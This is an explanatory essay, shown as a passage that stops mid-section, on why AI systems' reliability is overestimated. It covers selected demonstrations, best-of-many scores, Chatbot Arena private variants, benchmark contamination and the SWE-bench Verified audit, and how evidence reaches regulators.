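# Why evaluators and regulators overestimate the reliability of AI systems

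## What does it mean to overestimate an AI system's reliability?

Evaluators test an artificial intelligence (AI) system before people rely on it, and use the results to predict how it will behave in ordinary use. For example, they give language models exam-style questions, run medical imaging software on archives of old scans, and try out cars' steering software on tracks and public roads. They overestimate a system's reliability when it fails more often in ordinary use than they predicted. This common problem is called the "evaluation gap". *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites that year's International AI Safety Report on two ways the gap arises: test results are inflated, or the test setting differs from the real world.

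### Reliability, capability and average accuracy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines reliability as the ability of a thing to do its job without failing, over a stated time and under stated conditions. NIST takes this definition from an international standard. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They also argue that the evidence expires when the developer (the company that makes or sells the system) changes the model or its tools.

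Evaluators can define failure in different ways. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system notices that it lacks the information to answer and passes the question to a human. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, since the same reasoning may well give a wrong answer next time. A test that marks only final answers would score the first case as a failure and the second as a success.

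Capability, unlike reliability, is what a system can do at least some of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, which succeeds at some task 70% of the time. The agent clearly has the capability. In five independent attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once but a 17% chance of succeeding every time. One success is enough for a demonstration, but a business that gives the agent the same task five times a day needs all five attempts to succeed. A pocket calculator, by contrast, has very little capability and very high reliability.

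Average accuracy, the share of test cases that a system gets right, is also not enough to establish how reliable it is. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance, gives an example from a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems). A group of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on any given question, and more of the variation was between questions. On the logic problems, a model was more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Someone deploying a model for the table problems could hope to identify the questions it tends to get wrong and send them to a person. That would help less with the logic problems, because the questions a model gets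 wrong change more from one attempt to the next.

The evidence suggests that making an AI system more accurate does little to make it more reliable, short of the point where it never fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. They used two benchmarks, which cover a narrow part of what agents do. But a Stanford laboratory found something similar in image-recognition models, in a project funded by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The laboratory evaluated more than 500 models on five measures of reliability, and almost every change to the training improved one measure and left the others about the same. The main exception was starting from an already trained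 model. Real-world performance, which usually hasn't been measured yet, may also stay the same when a measured score improves.

How much this matters depends on who checks the output. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant to a programmer who reads every line before using it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the same agent may be unacceptable when it runs unattended, where each failure reaches the customer directly.

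### Random error and bias

A test score can contain both systematic and random error, and more testing reduces only the random error. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of a measurement's error that stays constant, or varies predictably, across repeated measurements. The rest is random error. JCGM reserves the word "bias" for an estimate of systematic error, but most people use it for the systematic error itself, as the rest of this discussion will.

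Random error shrinks as the number of test cases grows. If a system passes 98% of *n* independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 / *n*). That is 0.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 0.09 points for 100,000. The same reasoning can give an upper bound on the failure rate, the highest rate compatible with the results. But the formula doesn't account for where the cases came from. If they are easier than the cases users will bring, adding more of them narrows the margin of error without correcting the overestimate of how reliable the system will be in use.

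The best-documented example of overestimated reliability comes from outside AI. In 2021, two very large online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Health authorities were separately counting the doses, so the survey results could be checked. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues did this in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. The survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high by May, yet its margin of error was too small to see on a graph. An Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, tracked the true figure well. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 responses gave an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have.

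The arithmetic behind that collapse is worth following, because it carries over to test cases. Bradley and colleagues write the error of a survey average as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × σ

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* the size of the sample, σ the spread of the answers, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer ends up in the sample. In round figures, with 250 million adults, 250,000 responses and half the population vaccinated, σ is 0.5 and the middle term is about 32. A correlation of just 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey then produces an error of about 16 percentage points. In an AI test, cases take the place of people, and whether the system handles a case correctly takes the place of whether a person is vaccinated. If the cases it handles correctly are even slightly more likely to be included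 in the test, the test can greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

Error bars on AI benchmarks can also give false comfort, because they don't account for differences between the benchmark's questions and the questions a system will get in use. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. It shows that the margin of error is wider for the larger population, sometimes so wide that two models that differ on the benchmark no longer differ significantly. But even the wider margin covers only the chance involved in which questions were drawn from that population.

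### A system that scores 98% and works 89% of the time

An invented example shows how biases add up. A developer reports that its system succeeds on 98% of test cases, but that figure comes from the best of many runs under slightly different settings. A typical run scored 96%. Some of the questions had also leaked into the system's training data, and without that advantage the score drops to 93%. Finally, the test had a larger share of easy cases than users bring. After correcting for that difference, the system succeeds on 89% of users' cases.

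| | Success | Failures per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 98% | 2 |
| Typical run in place of the best run | 96% | 4 |
| Without the help of leaked questions | 93% | 7 |
| With the mix of cases that users bring | 89% | 11 |

The reported score of 98% is only nine points too high, but the system fails five and a half times as often as reported, on 11% of tasks instead of 2%. A company that gives it 10,000 tasks a day and has enough staff to clean up 200 failures will get 1,100.

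Bias does more harm the closer the reported score is to 100%, so it does the most harm when a system looks ready for use. If the reported failure rate is *f* and the bias is *b*, the true failure rate is 1 + *b*/*f* times the reported one. With a reported score of 60%, the same nine-point bias would mean 49 failures in 100 instead of 40, which is unwelcome but probably wouldn't change anyone's plans.

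More testing would help only a little here. Luck affects scores less in longer tests, so the two points from choosing the best run would shrink to the extent that the runs differed by luck. The other seven points would stay the same unless someone found new questions or a better mix.

In practice, biases can't simply be added together, because they overlap. If the leaked questions were mostly easy ones that the system would have answered correctly anyway, the leak added fewer correct answers than there were leaked questions. A score already at 97% can also rise by only three more points, however many other biases are present. Some errors lower scores instead. τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, had errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose markedly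 across the models. An evaluator who used the full set would have marked systems down for correct work, which might have accidentally offset part of an inflated score. Correcting one bias and leaving the rest can therefore move an evaluator's estimate further from the truth.

### How the evidence reaches regulators

In the United States, a medical device usually needs a decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The most common route is 510(k) clearance. According to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the manufacturer must show "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use and be as safe and effective as the predicate, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDA usually decides within 90 days, based on information the manufacturer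 submits. High-risk devices go through premarket approval, for which, according to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the manufacturer must supply evidence of safety and effectiveness that doesn't rely on comparison with another device. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) came through the 510(k) route and 21 through premarket approval. If the evidence for a predicate overstated its safety or effectiveness, a device cleared by comparison with it may be overestimated too.

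Cars, by contrast, are self-certified. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards and needs no government approval before selling it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has held this position for decades. In 1971, it told a maker of tow-truck bodies that it "does not 'approve' vehicles or equipment". NHTSA (2020) restated the manufacturer's duty to certify and added that the test procedures in the standards govern the agency's own compliance checks. The main public correction is a recall, which comes after sale. Under NHTSA's definition, a recall follows when the manufacturer or the agency determines that a vehicle creates an unreasonable safety risk or falls short of a minimum standard. The manufacturer must then tell the owners and fix the problem for free. NHTSA notes that many recalls are voluntary, while others follow an investigation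 or a court order. A recall can be carried out through a wireless software update.

The European Union uses conformity assessment. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a developer must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. For some systems, an outside organisation called a "notified body" examines the developer's documentation and quality controls. For many others, the developer carries out the assessment itself. Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Scrut, a company that sells compliance software, describes validity and reliability as central to those requirements. The EU route can resemble either of the American ones, depending on whether an outside organisation reviews the documentation before sale.

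### Where the bias comes from

On all three routes, the developer produces much of the evidence, and five things tend to make that evidence, or people's interpretation of it, too favourable. First, developers publish the runs and demonstrations that went well. Second, test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data (contamination), so the model can reproduce answers that it could not have worked out. Third, the mix of cases in the test (the test distribution) is often cleaner or easier than the mix in use. Fourth, developers often run the trials of their own products, so the party with the most to gain chooses the cases, the scoring rule and what to publish. Fifth, even when the score is unaffected, people who watch a system do something that would take a human real understanding tend to assume that it has the rest of a human's abilities.

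## How do demonstrations and selected results mislead?

A product demonstration usually shows a success. The audience doesn't see how many attempts came before it, or which tasks the developer tried and dropped. So a system that works 30% of the time can produce as impressive a video as one that works 99% of the time.

### At least one success, or no failures

Evaluators use two measures for repeated attempts. The first, pass@k ("pass at k"), is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then:

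pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

If a system succeeds 30% of the time and gets eight attempts, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that it fails all eight is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The chance that it succeeds all eight times is 0.3⁸, or about 0.007% (roughly one in 15,000).

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 (pass@8) | Eight successes in 8 (pass^8) |
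|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.000001% |
| 30% | 94% | 0.007% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

Selection also removes most of the evidence that a success would otherwise provide. Suppose viewers don't know whether a robot succeeds 30% or 99% of the time. If the developer makes up to eight attempts and publishes a success, the probability that a video appears is 94% for the worse robot and nearly 100% for the better one, so the video barely helps viewers tell which robot they are seeing. If the developer had committed to a single public attempt, the better robot would be 3.3 times as likely to succeed as the worse one. With eight public attempts, it would be about 14,000 times as likely to succeed in all eight.

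pass@k became popular for testing models that write computer programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) worked out how to estimate it without bias. It suits that job because automatic tests can pick out a program that works, and the user never has to deal with the others. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer gets only one of the attempts. To estimate it, they run each task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes. With three successes in ten runs, 3 of the 45 possible pairs are both successes, so pass^2 is 6.7%. Simply squaring the measured 30% would give 9%. On average that shortcut makes a system look more consistent than it is, because a lucky measurement raises the result by more than an unlucky one lowers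 it.

Yao and colleagues then average pass^8, the chance that a model succeeds at a task on all eight attempts, over their tasks. A model's success rate usually differs between tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of their retail tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Someone preparing a demonstration can choose from the dependable ones, and the audience then learns little about the tasks left out, even if every live attempt succeeds.

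In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026) calls pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, "exponentially forgiving". A 20-sided die has a 5% chance of coming up 20 on one roll, but a 99.4% chance of doing so at least once in 100 rolls. Brooker still accepts the measure where the tasks are simple, the checking is reliable and no human has to sit through the failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is less critical, saying that the choice between pass@k and pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, depends on whether the product needs one success or consistent success. Some newer benchmarks report consistency separately. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate, so an agent that can do a task once but not repeatedly gets a low ratio.

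### Staged and edited demonstrations

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving on streets and a highway in California. An opening caption stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "The car is driving itself." Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted it with the words "Tesla drives itself".

More than five years later, in July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, the director of software for Tesla's Autopilot, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash about how the team had made the video. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes, but a human must keep watching the road. According to *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report published by KSL, the car followed a predetermined route that the team had mapped in 3D. Drivers took control during test runs, and a test car hit a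 fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show that it could park with no driver. Asked whether the video showed the performance of the Autopilot that customers could buy at the time, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system". Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*, noted that neither the video nor the company's public comments mentioned the failed runs.

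The Tesla team had hidden both the failed attempts and the preparation. Google's December 2023 video of its Gemini model mainly hid the help the model received. The video appeared to show Gemini watching a person's hands and answering spoken questions in real time. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had sped up the responses. It then confirmed to the BBC that it had given the model still images and written prompts, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. The prompt for one scene explained a geography game and gave examples of a right and a wrong answer, but in the video Gemini seems to invent the game after looking at a map.

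Google had published most of this itself on the day of the release. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on the company's developer blog, goes through the prompts one by one. For a trick with a ball under one of three cups, the presenter told Gemini how to write down the ball's position and worked through two swaps as examples. Gemini then got the third swap right. Chen adds that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confuses it. Viewers could not have learned about this failure from the video alone.

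Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real", saying that the prompts and responses were real and that Google had only shortened parts of it. But real outputs can still misrepresent the task, because a model that can answer a written question about three chosen photographs may not be able to follow a live scene, where it would have to find the relevant moments itself. After an inquiry by an American advertising watchdog, Google agreed to unlist the video, which removed it from search results. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) states that the watchdog did not judge the claims on their merits.

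Robot videos have since raised the same doubts. In June 2026, a company called Qualia posted a clip of a lifelike humanoid washing dishes, with a caption about making robots work "on the floor, not in a demo". When viewers asked questions, the founder, Fabian Kerj, admitted that the humanoid was not a real robot, Futurism reported. A less clear case occurred at Tesla's Autonomy Visualized event in Miami in December 2025. An Optimus robot handing out water bottles raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). The gesture would make sense if a remote operator had been taking off a headset, but this is unconfirmed.

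Musk has since said that nearly all current demonstrations of complex robot behavior follow a routine planned in advance, with someone working a remote control, according to 中国蓝新闻's *马斯克称演示机器人是预编排不是真AI* (2026), a Chinese news item. Musk sells a competing robot, so his estimate is hardly neutral. But he proposed a sensible test, which is whether a robot can handle situations it hasn't met before.

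### What one success proves

A genuine success does prove that a task is possible. If people doubt that any robot can fold a shirt, one robot folding one shirt settles the question, even if it failed 50 times first. For some purposes, that is all anyone needs to know. A mathematical proof that passes a computer check is valid even if the model produced a hundred bad ones before it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a protected network also needs only one success.

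Demonstrations can reasonably change forecasts too. A robotics expert interviewed by Scientific American used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. The expert had expected robots to take much longer to plausibly do anything useful in a human space, "even as a demo". On this view, the demonstration is evidence of what robots can do at all, and making them dependable will still take years. Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) likewise describes a significant gap between the videos and proof that the same robots can do the tasks repeatedly in the real world.

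However, a success only proves that what actually happened is possible. Tesla's video, which left out the failed runs, is evidence that a car could complete a route mapped in advance, but not that it could have driven down a street nobody had mapped. Qualia's video provides no evidence about robots.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Selection can inflate a score even when nobody stages anything and the developer measures every result honestly. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a model and tests each one with a standard error of 2 percentage points. (A test of about 500 questions has roughly that standard error when a model gets 70% right.) Some versions will score a little above their true level and others a little below. If the developer publishes the highest score, it will probably overstate how good that version is.

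If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true level. With a standard error of 2 points, that is about 3 points. The expected inflation is 1.1 points with two versions and 4.5 with 50. The developer has reported a real test score, but if someone tests the winning version again on new questions, its score will fall on average by the full amount of the inflation.

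In practice, the versions usually differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score tends to find a better model. If the true differences are about as large as the measurement errors, roughly half of the winner's apparent lead is real and half is luck, but readers can't work out these shares from a single published score.

Developers can also choose how to run a test. Reiter (2025) describes a dispute over SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. OpenAI reported a much higher score for its o1 model than an outside researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, got when running the benchmark. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the set-up were perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

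### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most thorough study of this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the scores were influencing how people judged billions of dollars of investment.

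*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers privately tested many variants of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

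Researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names to measure the effect directly. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The paper's estimate of the inflation from testing many variants is much weaker. It comes from a simulation, and the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Under the same assumptions, testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain. The difference matters because a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of battles and a 50-point lead to about 57%.

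In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the estimate. It said the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It calculated a gain of around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also denied favouring any developer, saying that all of them may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine.

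LMArena is probably right that 100 points far overstates the effect of luck alone. The margins of error on the two identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points for each. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical variants would look about 22 points better than it was, equivalent to winning 53% of battles instead of 50%. That is a small difference in quality, but 17 points spanned four places on the leaderboard.

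LMArena also pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the best of many scores can gain from noise alone. LMArena's stronger argument is that any large gain must come from a variant that really is better, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. But private testing can help developers find their best model and still inflate the published score.

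Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, with no option to withdraw it, and to set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes after release. Previously a model could appear on the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to those would roughly halve the inflation due to luck, while scoring the model on the fresh votes alone would remove it.

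## What happens when test questions are in the training data?

Leaked questions raise a model's score because it can answer some of them from memory. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions of some kind. Its developer tests it on a benchmark where a fifth of the questions had leaked into the training data, and the model gets 95% of those right. Its score is then:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%

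Leaked questions inflate the score by their share of the test times the gap between the model's success rates on leaked and new questions, here 0.2 × 35 = 7 points. A model that already solves 90% of new questions would gain only one point from the same leak, so leaks raise weak models' scores more than strong models' scores.

Unequal leaks can also change the order of a ranking:

| Model | Success on new questions | Share of test leaked | Reported score |
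|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | a fifth | 67% |
| B | 65% | none | 65% |
| B, with the same leak as A | 65% | a fifth | 71% |

Model A can beat model B on a benchmark, even though B is better at new questions, if more of the test questions leaked into A's training data. With equal leaks, B would stay ahead, and someone using the benchmark only to pick the better model would still choose correctly. But developers collect and filter their training data differently, so there is little reason to expect equal leaks.

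### How the questions get in

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, and researchers usually put benchmarks online so that others can use them. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and searched it for questions from 24 benchmarks. Some benchmarks had originally taken their questions from the web. People had also copied benchmark questions into online quizzes or quoted them as examples in blog posts and papers. Xu and colleagues counted a question as leaked if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared in the text. In one large collection of filtered web pages, they found that 28% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, had leaked. Most of the leaked questions in that collection appeared with the correct answer. Leaks can happen quickly. A web crawl from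 January 2025 already contained three of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that keeping a test private prevents only the most direct form of contamination. If someone writes a private medical test from published case reports, a model may know the answers from the reports. The answer to a prediction question leaks if the event happens before the model's training ends. A newly written question can also follow a template so familiar that the model doesn't need the reasoning the question was meant to test. The paper also counts answers that an agent finds during the test, for example in the version history of the software it has to repair. These answers were never in the training data, but they inflate the score in the same way.

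Developers can also fit a model to a test even if none of its questions have leaked. They try a setting, keep it if the score improves, and repeat this hundreds of times on the same test. This is another way of selecting the best of many scores, and a whole research field may do it for years.

### What the detection methods miss

Many developers search their own training data for text that overlaps with test questions and delete the matches. These searches miss reworded or translated questions, and an exact search like Xu and colleagues' can miss a question whose wording differs only slightly. Outsiders usually can't run these searches because few developers publish their training data.

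An outsider can instead prompt a model to recite the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Chinese open-weight model, completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, did so for 3.8%. Neither model did so for any problem in a more recently released benchmark.

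The leak had already misled researchers. Several teams had reported that Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the training rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500, but when they switched to newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

Recall tests can err both ways. A model may benefit from a question that it can't recite, and it may guess details that it never saw. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file for tasks in a software benchmark up to 76% of the time. The models were also right up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark, so the 76% figure doesn't prove a leak by itself.

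Evaluators also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A drop after the cutoff suggests that the older questions leaked, although the newer ones may be harder. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, showed that the absence of a drop is weak evidence that nothing leaked. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems published after their cutoffs. When the researchers had another model reword the problems without changing the solutions, the clear drop disappeared. They also tested questions based on 40 papers known to be in an open model's training data. A method that traces a model's answers back to its training data ranked the right paper first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of questions that a model had composed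 from the same papers.

Other detectors look for statistical traces of training in the model's output, such as unusual confidence in the exact wording of a test. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) evaluated detection methods on 25 open models and concluded that the methods can't yet consistently verify whether a model has been exposed to a test. None could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a developer had used for training.

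### Writing the test again

The most direct check is to create a new test as similar as possible to the old one and see whether scores fall. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two sets of labelled images, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Researchers had tuned image-recognition models on both sets for almost ten years, so many people expected the scores to be inflated. The team collected new images from the same sources and had people label them using the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

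But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the models that scored highest on the original test lost slightly less than the others. If years of tuning had caused the drop, the later models should have lost more, since their developers had more past results to tune against. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was an unlikely cause and that the new images were probably a little harder.

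Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later explained most of the ImageNet drop in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). The new test was supposed to match the old one on how often people agreed that an image fitted its label. This measure was noisy, so some images got in by luck and were harder than they seemed. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Reusing the test had inflated scores only slightly, and much of the apparent evidence for inflation came from an error in the replication.

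In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, ran a parallel test on language models. They started from GSM8k, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without using any language model. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe the new test, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They matched it to GSM8k in the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. To check the match, they asked annotators to pick the one new problem out of five. The annotators succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. People also solved about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes.

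Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new test. Scores dropped consistently across the Phi and Mistral families, and models that assigned higher probability to the old questions tended to drop more. But the leading models of the time did about equally well on both tests. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned some arithmetic in addition to memorizing some answers.

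The leading developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough to solve the problems without leaked answers. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and they doubt that the company had protected only its largest model from leaks. This explanation fits the arithmetic above, in which a model that already solves nearly every problem can gain almost nothing from leaked answers. It also means that a model can do equally well on a parallel test even though the original questions were in its training data.

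### How much a leaked question helps

An evaluator who knows that a question leaked still doesn't know how many points to subtract. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained dozens of small language models from scratch, mixing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test into the training data. Up to about ten copies barely changed the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the whole gain vanished. Their largest model was tiny by commercial standards, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so fewer copies may be enough to inflate a commercial model's score.

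*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found a different result with larger models. Singh invented tasks whose answers depended on a private fact, so that a model without the fact could only guess among four options. Singh then trained each model further on the facts for half of the tasks, repeating every record 32 times. This raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points over the 25% expected from guessing, so the models still got most of the leaked tasks wrong. Much of the gain survived when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks.

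The two experiments probably got different results because they tested different kinds of memory. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to write out a whole solution, while Singh's only had to connect a task with one fact. In any case, the 95% success on leaked questions in the example above is far from guaranteed.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. The model receives a written description of a problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it. Hidden tests then check the model's fix. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and removed those with obvious faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported two serious problems with it.

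One problem was leakage. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question models from three developers about each task for up to 15 turns:

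- OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced the exact reference fix for one task after seeing a snippet of the description.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed, and quoted a comment in the code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which OpenAI says received only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

The other problem was grading. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct work. For example, one test tried to import a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description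 hadn't requested. The remaining seven had other faults. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model often failed.

Leaked fixes raise scores, while tests that reject correct work lower them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that met every requirement in the task descriptions, with no inside knowledge, might score only about 84%. The best models scored about 81% at the time.

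The errors don't simply cancel out, because leaks help most on the flawed tasks. A model that has memorized the name "get_annotation" passes where an equally skilled model fails, and OpenAI found evidence that models trained on a task were more likely to solve it because they had memorized details like this.

OpenAI published examples of leaks but didn't say how common they were. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure this by revealing each task to a model piece by piece and having experts judge whether the model supplied details it hadn't been given. For every model they tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed some sign of a leak, including cases where the model only named the right file, which it might have guessed. The models recalled part of the fix, or details of the tests, in more than 18% of tasks. An overlap search reveals little of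 this. Xu and colleagues had found only one of the 500 tasks in their January 2025 web crawl, but developers also train on the projects' own code and release notes.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the software by renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it, while leaving the bug in place. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. To check that the disguise hadn't simply made the tasks harder, they tried it on 110 tasks created after one of the models was released. That model solved 17.3% with or without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. The same model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and an equal proportional drop here would have been about five tasks.

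OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and less serious leaks. Anthropic still uses the benchmark but looks for tasks that show signs of memorization and excludes them from its headline scores, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

### Close equivalents of test questions

A training example can teach a model to solve a test question without sharing any of the question's wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this "soft contamination" in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They count an example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They searched for such duplicates in the published training data of the model Olmo 3, covering a 1% sample of the general text and all of the data from later training stages.

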